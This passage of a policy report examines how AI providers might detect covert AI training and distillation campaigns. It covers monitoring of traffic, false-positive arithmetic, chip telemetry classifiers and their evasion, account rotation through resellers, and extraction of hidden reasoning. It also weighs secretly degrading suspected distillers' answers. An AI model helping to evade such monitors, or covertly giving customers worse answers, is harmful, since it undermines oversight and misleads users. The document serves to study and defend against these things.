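A model with 7 billion weights can train on one machine with eight chips. A much larger one won't fit, so engineers put some of its layers on one machine and some on the next, or split the arithmetic of each layer among several chips. The code has to specify this split, which makes it a useful sign of large-scale training, but not a conclusive one, because companies that only run very large models also split them up. The monitor would have to look for the parts of the code that only training needs, such as the optimiser.

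The scripts that start a job on a cluster are better evidence of large-scale training. A run on 4,096 chips, with eight to a machine, needs a script that starts 512 machines and assigns each one its place in the group. An engineer can delete the number of machines before pasting the script into a chat window, but an agent working inside the project's code will usually come across it.

Code that handles hardware failures also reveals the size of a run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, a machine with eight chips would fail about once every 260 days, and its owner could restart the job by hand. Meta's cluster had a failure about every three hours. Anyone running a cluster of that size has to save checkpoints (copies of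 the partly trained model) often and needs software that replaces broken machines and resumes training without an engineer.

Reinforcement learning at scale needs its own infrastructure, including thousands of sandboxes that run the model's attempts at once, programs that score them, and a system that sends the updated weights back to the machines generating the next attempts. A customer may also mention how many chips the project has, which is the easiest sign to read but also the easiest to falsify.

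None of this reveals the engineer's purpose. Purpose would matter less under a ban, because training above a certain size without a licence would itself be the offence. The provider would therefore mainly need a list of licence holders.

A provider that looks only for signs of scale misses important small-scale research. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. A hidden project could get help with experiments of that size without revealing a large cluster. The provider could look for new training methods instead, but then it would flag many students and academics.

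### Fifty guilty accounts among ten million

Suppose a provider has 10 million developer accounts, and 50 of them belong to people working on covert projects. Its monitor flags 95% of the guilty accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. These figures are illustrative, and the false-positive rate is a fairly optimistic one. The monitor would flag 47 or 48 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged account is guilty would be

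$$\frac{47.5}{47.5 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

If a reviewer spent half an hour on each account, the list would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose it keeps 90% of the guilty accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. About 143 accounts would remain, about 43 of them guilty, and the reviewer could get through all of them in two weeks.

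| Stage | Guilty accounts | Innocent accounts | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 50 | 9,999,950 | 0.0005% |
| After the first check | 47 or 48 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
| After an independent second check | about 43 | about 100 | 30% |
| After a second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | about 43 | about 5,000 | 0.8% |

The last row is probably closer to what would happen if the second check were another model reading the same transcripts. The innocent accounts that the first check flags belong to university groups with their own clusters, start-ups that adapt open-weight models, and cloud engineers who look after other people's training jobs. A second model would find the same things about them suspicious.

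*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models that searched computer logs for signs of hacking. The models flagged a lot of harmless activity, apparently because they were sensitive to unusual names and high volumes. A large but legal computing job may well have both.

A project that has disguised its code well enough to fool the first check will probably fool any other check that reads the code. A better second check would use different information, such as a register of licensed projects, the identity of whoever pays the bill, or records of which companies own large numbers of chips. An honest start-up would usually pass such a check easily, but a covert project would have to invent a convincing business.

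A provider would have better odds of finding this work under a ban, because fewer innocent customers would be doing anything similar. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its level before the ban, though he calls the figure speculative. Code for a 10,000-chip training run would then be much stronger evidence than it is today.

It may also be enough to catch one member of a project. If all 50 guilty accounts belonged to the same project, a much stricter monitor that caught each of them with a probability of only 10% would still catch at least one with a probability of

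$$1-(1-0.1)^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

and it could make far fewer false accusations. But this calculation assumes that the 50 people make their mistakes independently. If they all follow the same rules about what to paste into a chat window, the monitor may miss every one of them.

### How Anthropic analyses its traffic

Providers already study usage on a large scale without staff reading most of it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar subjects getting similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and another model removes any description that still contains private information.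 An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups.

The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a billion would cost about $490,000 at the same rate. Long agent sessions would cost more because they contain much more text to summarise.

For safety investigations, Anthropic removes some of these protections. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy filter, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination did, so the company banned the accounts. This suggests that the same method might find a training project that has spread its work across many accounts.

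A covert project would be harder to find than a spam network, though. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't reliably determine what a user intends, and that it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour because it looks for patterns across many conversations. If fifty careful engineers asked ordinary programming questions, Clio would put their conversations in its largest group, because programming is the most common use of Claude.

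Clio may be more useful for correcting another monitor's mistakes. Anthropic used it to find harmless subjects that its safety classifiers often flagged, such as CV advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A provider could do the same to find innocent customers that its monitor for training work keeps flagging. Anthropic didn't automatically ban anyone based on Clio's groups, and no provider should do so when the base rate is as low as 50 in 10 million.

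### Contracts that forbid keeping records

Many businesses don't want a provider to store their prompts. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider deletes the text once the model has answered. It can still run classifiers while the model is working, but it can't later combine evidence from weeks of prompts. Tamkin and colleagues excluded customers with such contracts from their analysis.

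In March 2026, Anthropic completed an internal report on how a different retention policy could improve its safeguards. Its 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos, which took effect in June, was partly meant to catch attacks such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. The rule also covered customers who reached the models through other companies' clouds. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, blocks requests to Fable 5 unless the customer has agreed to share data with the model's provider.

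Thirty days may not be long enough to catch a careful project. In the example above, the odds that a given account is guilty start at about 1 to 200,000. Suppose each suspicious session is three times as likely to come from a covert project as from an innocent customer. Four such sessions would raise the odds by a factor of $3^4 = 81$, to about 1 to 2,500. Reaching even odds would take 11 or 12 sessions, which is almost three months for a project that produces one a week. The provider could keep each session's score after deleting the text, but a human reviewer would then have little to read.

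Anthropic has since loosened the rule. Its help page *Covered Models* says that eligible organisations can temporarily use the Fable models for their own internal applications without retention. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is supposed to replace this arrangement, starting in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, and that the records will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls.

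Banks strongly influenced the design. The head of an industry group told Help Net Security that eight of the group's members had helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look (*Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the demand that the human reviewer "needs to be one of their own".

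That arrangement makes sense for a bank, which wants to know if an employee or an intruder is misusing its account. It would be much less useful against a company that is a front for a covert project, because the reviewer would be part of the project. Automated monitoring could still help if its alerts went to the provider and the customer couldn't suppress them. Otherwise, the provider would have to rely on checking customers carefully before giving them control of their records.

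### What the chips can reveal

Inspectors could also watch the chips that do the training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips can report every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings, which reveal nothing about the data or the model, came from about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip, covering training, inference and other work such as video processing.

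The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. The method works partly because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. Both run each token forward through the model's network, but training also works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

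Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the classifier. It averaged 95% on kinds of disguise it hadn't been trained on. It did best when the training used several chips at once, detecting at least 99.6%, which is reassuring because large models need many chips. The disguises hardest to detect came from an attacker who had studied the classifier's inner workings. The improved classifier detected between 43% and 87% of those when it hadn't been trained on that particular disguise.

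These results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings. A data centre's owner could otherwise send the inspectors false numbers, so the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that owners could get around monitoring done by chips or attached devices until research on securing it makes substantial progress.

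False alarms would add up here as well. In a data centre with 100,000 chips running only inference, a 3.06% error rate would mean about 3,000 flagged chips at any moment. Inspectors could act only after hours of repeated flags, which would remove errors caused by brief fluctuations. It wouldn't remove errors caused by a legal job that looks like training, because that job would keep being flagged.

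### Training spread over many small sites

Inspectors can't monitor chips they don't know about. Rahman simulated a developer who linked many small sites over ordinary internet connections and kept each site below the MIRI treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. In the simulation, $1.6 million of hardware could pass the treaty's cap of $10^{24}$ operations within two years, and about $91 million of hardware spread over 101 sites could match the computing power used to train GPT-4.

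The resulting model would be worse than one trained normally with GPT-4's computing power, because each small site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimates that it would be about as good as a model trained normally with 37% as many operations. His simulation also extrapolates a long way. He fitted its main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, and the largest real run he cites used about half of the $10^{24}$ operations. But the cheapest case needs only two sites, so the finding that someone could break the cap this way doesn't depend on the larger extrapolations.

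Watching internet traffic would hardly help, because the sites would encrypt their data and exchange less of it than an average American home connection can carry. Rahman recommends rewarding whistleblowers, tracking chips, inspecting sites at short notice and adding a memory limit to the registration rule. He calculates that the memory limit would force the developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality and raise the cost of a $10^{25}$-operation run by about half. A larger operation would also involve more people who might reveal it.

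MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post that preceded the paper, says such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret if countries used these measures together. Rahman's own ratings are more cautious. He thinks whistleblower programmes would work well against private groups but poorly against states, and he rates chip tracking as only moderately effective against states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

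### What each method misses

Reading a provider's traffic and watching chips would catch quite different projects.

| What the covert project does | Reading the provider's traffic | Watching registered chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in a registered data centre without outside help | Misses it | Probably catches it |
| Trains on hidden chips and asks a served model to debug the code | May catch it | Misses it |
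| Uses a served model to plan small banned experiments | May catch it from the subject, not the scale | Misses it |
| Trains at many small unregistered sites, with software that a served model helped write | May catch it | Misses it |
| Runs an open-weight or stolen model on hidden chips | Misses it | Misses it |

In the second row, the typical case of research uplift, the only evidence is in the text sent to the provider. In the fourth row, the software might stand out more than usual, because few legitimate customers need to train a large model over home internet connections.

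Scher considers secret data centres (the last row) the hardest problem for any ban, especially once AI models can do research well enough that a project needs only chips, not human experts.

A treaty would also have to deal with providers that only pretend to monitor. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to what a provider's classifiers look for, but very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers check everything. One possible check, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers, is to rerun a recorded request, which gives exactly the same output if the inspector has enough detail about the hardware and software. Another of the papers proposes keeping fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that its owner can't swap in different records later. Both methods require someone to keep the inputs, which customers with zero-retention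 contracts want to avoid.

### Monitoring compared with refusing

Engineers on a covert project can reword a request until the model stops refusing it, but they can't tell whether monitoring has flagged them. Once the provider closes an account, the owner will know that something gave it away. The provider could keep watching to find the rest of the group, but it would be helping the project in the meantime.

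Monitoring also disrupts legitimate users less. If the monitor wrongly flags the engineer whose training run stalls every night, she still gets her patch. At worst, a stranger reads her code and decides that she is harmless. Unlike Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5, monitoring doesn't weaken anyone's answers, although customers may object just as strongly to having their work stored and read.

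The main weakness of reading traffic is that the project has already received help by the time the provider notices. If the provider needs two months to become suspicious, the project may have finished the software that runs its cluster, and that software will keep working after the provider closes the accounts. The project would lose only the help it still needed, such as daily debugging and the design of later experiments. The provider could act sooner on less evidence, but would accuse many more innocent customers.

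The value of late detection depends on what can be done afterward. At present, a provider can close the accounts and perhaps tell the authorities, but the users can try again under new names. Under a treaty with inspections, a single well-founded report could lead inspectors to a cluster that isn't listed in any chip register. That risk might deter a government from using foreign models at all, even if the provider never refused a request.

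## How are distillation campaigns detected and cut off?

Distillation campaigns are easier to spot than hidden research projects because they need many more answers from the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of campaigns they found.

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). It repeated the accusation in a memorandum to Congress in February 2026. On February 23, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, targeting Claude's skill at programming and using tools as an agent. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek made about 150,000,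 in which it had Claude solve reasoning tasks and grade answers. It also had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored subjects.

In June, Anthropic told senators and White House officials about a larger campaign by operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab, as The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports. The campaign involved almost 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

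The numbers had grown again by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for five companies. The counts cover different periods, so the last column shows the daily average for each company.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
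| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

By this count, DeepSeek made more exchanges on an average day in July than in the whole campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February. DeepSeek may have expanded its efforts, or Anthropic may have become better at spotting them.

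Some of these companies also used Claude for AI research. Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement learning environments and study model architectures, and SenseTime, another Chinese company, used it to launch and monitor training runs. These cases show that a provider can find AI research in its own traffic. But Anthropic was investigating distillation, and might not have found the research if the same companies hadn't also been collecting answers on a huge scale.

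The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, also from September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have been distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew. Their list overlaps with Anthropic's but leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, while Anthropic's report has no case involving StepFun.

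On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. The operators worked entirely through exchanges with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations.

### Denials and independent evidence

China's government rejects the accusations. When the White House made similar claims in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Detailed replies from the companies are hard to find. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's latest claims in October.

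No outsider seems to have checked the traffic records behind any of the counts. The accusers partly agree with each other. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Anthropic says that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. The three agencies behind the advisory may have their own intelligence, but Anthropic shares its technical evidence with the authorities, so the advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

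The advisory also has some odd details. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, so the claim can only be true of later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an OpenAI account.

Anthropic has a political interest in the subject, because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have gone public in February to build a case against Chinese companies getting more chips, according to TechInformed. That would explain the timing, but it doesn't make the records false. The claim that Chinese companies collected answers on a large scale seems well supported. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the providers for the exact counts and for which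 company was behind which account.

### Signs of a campaign

Distillers want training data for particular skills, so they send many prompts of the same kind, such as the data analyst prompt that Anthropic published. A legitimate business may also send many nearly identical prompts, because software built on a model usually puts the same instructions around each user's question. But a business has little reason to send them from hundreds of accounts under different names.

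Timing is another sign. According to Help Net Security, the agencies tell providers to look for accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user, and for new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately. They also suggest looking for personal subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large company. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock. No person types that steadily, but an agent might, so round-the-clock use will become a weaker sign as more customers leave agents working overnight.

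Providers can also detect campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was spreading a single workload across them. A shared payment method is weak evidence by itself, because colleagues often use the same company card. Coordinated traffic is harder to explain innocently when the accounts supposedly have unrelated owners.

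Suddenly moving traffic to a new model can also be a sign of distillation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many customers try a new model on the first day, but a business with a working product usually tests the replacement before moving that much of its traffic.

Closing accounts can produce further evidence. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. If the same kind of request stops in one group of accounts and starts in another a few hours later, the provider has good reason to think one operator controls both.

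Identifying the company behind the accounts takes other evidence, such as internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. Anthropic says this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

### Why no single account need look suspicious

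A company that wants a million answers within 30 days would have to send a request every 2.6 seconds without a break if it used one account. If it used 5,000 accounts, each would send about seven requests a day, fewer than many students send.

Resellers make it easy to spread requests this way. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies get it through intermediaries that control large numbers of accounts and replace those that a provider closes. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a reviewer who read everything one account sent might find mostly ordinary questions. Several distillers may also share a network. For example, some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

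The provider therefore has to compare accounts with each other. Suppose one innocent account in a thousand sends prompts with a certain unusual structure. In a random group of 500 accounts, the expected number is

$$500 \times 0.001 = 0.5$$

If 300 of 500 accounts opened in the same week send such prompts, it isn't a coincidence, but it may be innocent. For example, 300 students on a university course could all open accounts in the first week of term and work on the same exercise. The provider could wait to see whether the accounts move on to the next exercise, as students would, but distillers would collect more data in the meantime.

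Distillers are at least easier to find than a covert project, because there are more guilty accounts. In the earlier example, a monitor caught 95% of guilty accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent ones, among 10 million in total. If 25,000 of the 10 million belonged to distillers, instead of 50 to a covert project, the chance that a flagged account was guilty would be

$$\frac{23{,}750}{23{,}750 + 9{,}975} \approx 70\%$$

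rather than 0.5%. That would be good enough for asking the flagged customers to prove who they are. It is much too low for punishing them without a further check, because three in ten would be innocent.

### From identity checks to bans

An identity check is the mildest response. Anthropic has tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. It may also ask existing users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. An honest customer loses a few minutes and perhaps some privacy. Resellers can still get around these checks by using credentials stolen from legitimate companies that have already passed them.

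Rate limits restrict how much each account can collect. If Anthropic had capped accounts at 200 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 15,000 accounts at its peak instead of about 3,500. That would have made the campaign more expensive without stopping it. A cap this low would also interrupt programmers whose agents send several hundred requests in an afternoon, so it makes more sense for new or suspicious accounts than for everyone. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic applies usage caps to persistent abusers.

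The provider can also move suspected distillers to a weaker model or make the model reason less before it answers. A distiller can still collect data, but the data is less useful.

A ban ends an account's access completely, but a reseller can replace the account. Anthropic says that banning accounts one at a time therefore achieves little, so it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it was also removing whole networks together, and was banning thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. Those figures indicate OpenAI's effort but not how much data the distillers still get, since resellers may be opening new accounts just as fast.

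Providers now also share signs of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Useful signals include internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. The White House has said it will also pass information about foreign distillation attempts to American AI companies, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

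One of Zhipu's campaigns shows why a provider may need this help. Zhipu gave hacking challenges to another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. From its own records, Anthropic would have seen a customer grading a lot of work, and the other company would have seen a customer solving a lot of security exercises. The combined records show both parts of a training pipeline, in which one model produces answers and another grades them.

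Sharing also makes mistakes more serious. If one provider wrongly suspects a customer, that customer can normally go to another, but not if the other providers have already received its details. Providers could reduce this risk by treating a shared signal as a reason to investigate rather than to ban.

### Should a provider weaken answers in secret?

The NSA, CISA and FBI want providers to subtly alter suspected distillers' answers or secretly move them to a weaker model. The argument for secrecy is that distillers react to the defenses they notice. Alibaba changed accounts after a ban. Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. It then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. If Claude Fable's answers had instead become worse without any visible sign,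 Zhipu might have spent weeks collecting useless data.

But large distillers already run quality checks that look for such tricks. A small business that pays for a served model probably has no such checks, and would be more likely to believe the weakened answers.

A company might use a served model to sort insurance claims, running the job every night from several accounts with the same instructions. If a monitor flags this pattern and the provider quietly moves the company to a weaker model, the share of wrongly sorted claims might rise from 2% to 6%. The company, still paying for the better model, may blame its own software and spend weeks looking for the fault, while some of its customers don't get the money they are owed. If the provider banned the company instead, the company would know the same day that something was wrong and could appeal.

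The harm to a wrongly suspected customer depends on how the provider changes its answers. Help Net Security lists several milder changes, such as giving correct information by a different line of reasoning or varying the style. These would do the customer little harm as long as the answers stayed correct.

The agencies do want providers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. Otherwise, someone testing a model for dangerous abilities might unknowingly test a weakened version and report that the model is safe. But a provider can only tell the researchers it knows about, which leaves out many students and small academic groups. A list of exempt researchers would also attract impostors, and fraudsters have already exploited Anthropic's security research programme to get accounts.

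Secret downgrading therefore seems defensible only when a provider has traced a group of accounts to a distiller with high confidence and a person has reviewed the evidence. When the provider only suspects distillation, an identity check or a visible limit is fairer and gives innocent customers a chance to correct the mistake. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on AI research help in June after much the same objection.

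### Did tighter security reduce extraction?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by "around 90 to 99 percent". This figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens they extract, which the company said was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It gives little indication of how many ordinary answers distillers still collect.

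Anthropic calls the evidence early and dates the progress to "recent months". According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic restricts API accounts opened since August 31 to make hidden reasoning harder to extract, and it began charging for certain blocked requests on September 24. If these measures caused much of the fall in attacks, the fall had lasted at most six weeks when Anthropic announced it on October 12.

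Anthropic also uses two classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and says they wrongly flag less than 0.1%. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. These measures have cost it a good deal of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

As KultureGeek points out, these are the company's own measurements and nobody has audited them. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if a distiller found a method that the classifiers missed, the measured amount would fall even if the real amount didn't. Distillers may also have moved to other providers, in which case a drop at Anthropic wouldn't mean less distillation overall.

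Even a real fall of 99% might leave enough exchanges to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 90 to 99%, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have remained. Guha and colleagues needed only 1.2 million examples for the large gains described earlier, although their student model was small and they could choose their examples freely. A large company training a leading model would probably want more, and would have to wait longer or pay more to get it. The Korean journalist 오 reports in *앤스로픽 "증류 공격 방어체계 강화...데이터 유출 90~99% 줄여* that Anthropic doesn't know how long the improvement will last and expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

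### Conversations bought from other people

A distiller can avoid the provider's account checks by buying other people's conversations with the model. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which pass requests on to a model, and these intermediaries recorded and sold the conversations. Some resellers do the same, often without their users' knowledge or consent.

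This traffic would show none of the usual signs of distillation. The users weren't distilling anything. They wrote their own prompts about their own work, during their normal working hours, and an identity check would confirm that they were real people. SenseTime didn't need to contact Anthropic to get the transcripts. The provider's best chance of stopping the trade is to find out which intermediaries sell logs and cut them off, but that would also cut off their legitimate users.

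Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations for training.

Other companies used their own customers' requests. Moonshot silently forwarded some questions meant for its Kimi models to Claude, showed users Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek similarly forwarded requests from selected users of programming tools. Xiaomi gave its users answers from its own model, but later replayed their conversations to Claude to produce training data. These requests were as varied as real use, which makes them harder to recognise by their content. But unlike SenseTime's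 purchases, they still had to pass through accounts that Anthropic could trace.

Many of the people whose conversations ended up in this traffic did not know it. One user who thought he was asking Kimi about surveillance footage was actually sending it to Claude. Anthropic believes he was probably connected to the Chinese military. The conversations Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

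A distiller that buys logs of other people's conversations can't choose the questions, ask for a grade on its own model's work or switch to a new model on the day it comes out. Many of the conversations will be about things its own model can already do. The logs also lack the source model's full reasoning, unless the distiller finds a way to recover it.

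## What is gained by hiding or shortening the model's reasoning?

American providers began hiding reasoning traces well before the campaigns of 2026. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw trace from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted this as OpenAI not wanting other models to train on reasoning work it had invested in. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, a documentation page from October 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full trace, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Customers who needed the full text from the Claude 4 models had to contact the sales team.

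### From a full trace to a bare answer

Output compression comes in several strengths. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, print what two commercial models returned for a school-level question. A boy has three apples, two oranges and two bananas, and eats one piece of fruit a day for a week. If pieces of the same kind are interchangeable, in how many orders can he eat them? The answer is

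$$\frac{7!}{3!\,2!\,2!} = \frac{5040}{24} = 210$$

The table goes from the weakest form of compression to the strongest.

| What the provider returns | What the customer gets for this question |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Everything the model wrote before answering, including false starts and checks |
| Summary of the trace | The formula, the arithmetic and the result |
| Encrypted trace | Unreadable characters, which the customer's software stores and sends back with the next request |
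| Final answer only | From GPT-5 mini, the formula, the arithmetic and a second way to reach 210 |
| Shortened final answer | 210 |

As long as the encryption holds, a customer learns no more from an encrypted trace than from a final answer. But the trace leaves the provider's computers, so anyone can collect it and look for a way to read it. A provider could avoid this by storing the trace on its own computers. Some customers' contracts forbid this storage, so OpenAI offers them encrypted traces instead.

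Hiding the trace doesn't hide the method, because GPT-5 mini still explains it in the final answer. Models explain their answers because customers usually want an explanation. Only shortening the answer would remove the explanation, and then a pupil who wanted to learn how to solve such problems would get nothing useful.

### What the three largest providers show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their leading models' raw reasoning from customers. They return a summary only on request, and can supply an encrypted version of the raw reasoning. Anthropic also has a newer setting, still in beta in November, that shows short progress notes between an agent's actions and hides the rest of the reasoning.

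In June, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* stated that customers might have to verify their organisation before getting reasoning summaries from the latest models. In August, Google still required customers to return its encrypted signatures in follow-up requests, even with reasoning set to the minimum.

All three companies charge for the whole trace. In an example from OpenAI, a response contains 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. Without a summary, the customer could read about 14% of the output it paid for.

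### Why a shorter text should teach less

A trace shows the student model how to break a problem into parts, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out. A bare answer shows only where the steps ended. The difference is visible in the quantity that a developer maximises when training on a teacher's text, which is a sum with one term for each token:

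$$\log q_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A trace of 8,000 tokens gives the student 8,000 small corrections, one for each next token in the solution, while the answer "210" alone gives it one or two.

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges. If each had yielded a trace of 8,000 tokens, the distillers would have collected

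$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 8{,}000 = 128\ \text{billion tokens}$$

With summaries of 400 tokens, they would have collected 6.4 billion tokens. The lengths are assumptions, though 8,000 is within OpenAI's stated range for its models' traces. Even the smaller total is about two thirds the size of the OpenThoughts training set.

Cutting a trace's tokens by a factor of twenty may not cut its training value by as much, because most of the tokens are routine. If a student model already gives a probability of 95% to the next token in some algebra, its error on that token ($-\log q_\theta$) is about 0.05. If it gives only 1% to the word that names the right method, its error there is about 4.6, or 90 times as large. A summary that names the method and omits the algebra keeps the part that the student probably wouldn't have written itself. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's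 thinking, which are useful to distillers as well as customers.

The distillers would also still have 16 million questions with answers, and could use those with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. However, a summary may leave out the attempts the model abandoned and the checks that caught its mistakes. These could matter a good deal for long tasks, where a student model has to learn to recover from errors.

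### What happened when students kept training

Earlier tests of defences against distillation usually trained a student model on the protected text and then measured its score. A company that wants a leading model would then train the student further with reinforcement learning, so Javaheri and colleagues also tested students after that stage.

They first compared distillation with reinforcement learning on eight open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using the same mathematics questions for both kinds of training. They tested the models on GSM8K (school word problems) and two harder sets, Minerva Math and MATH500. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone on every model except a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. That model tended to write Python code and invent its output, a habit that distillation removed and reinforcement learning strengthened.

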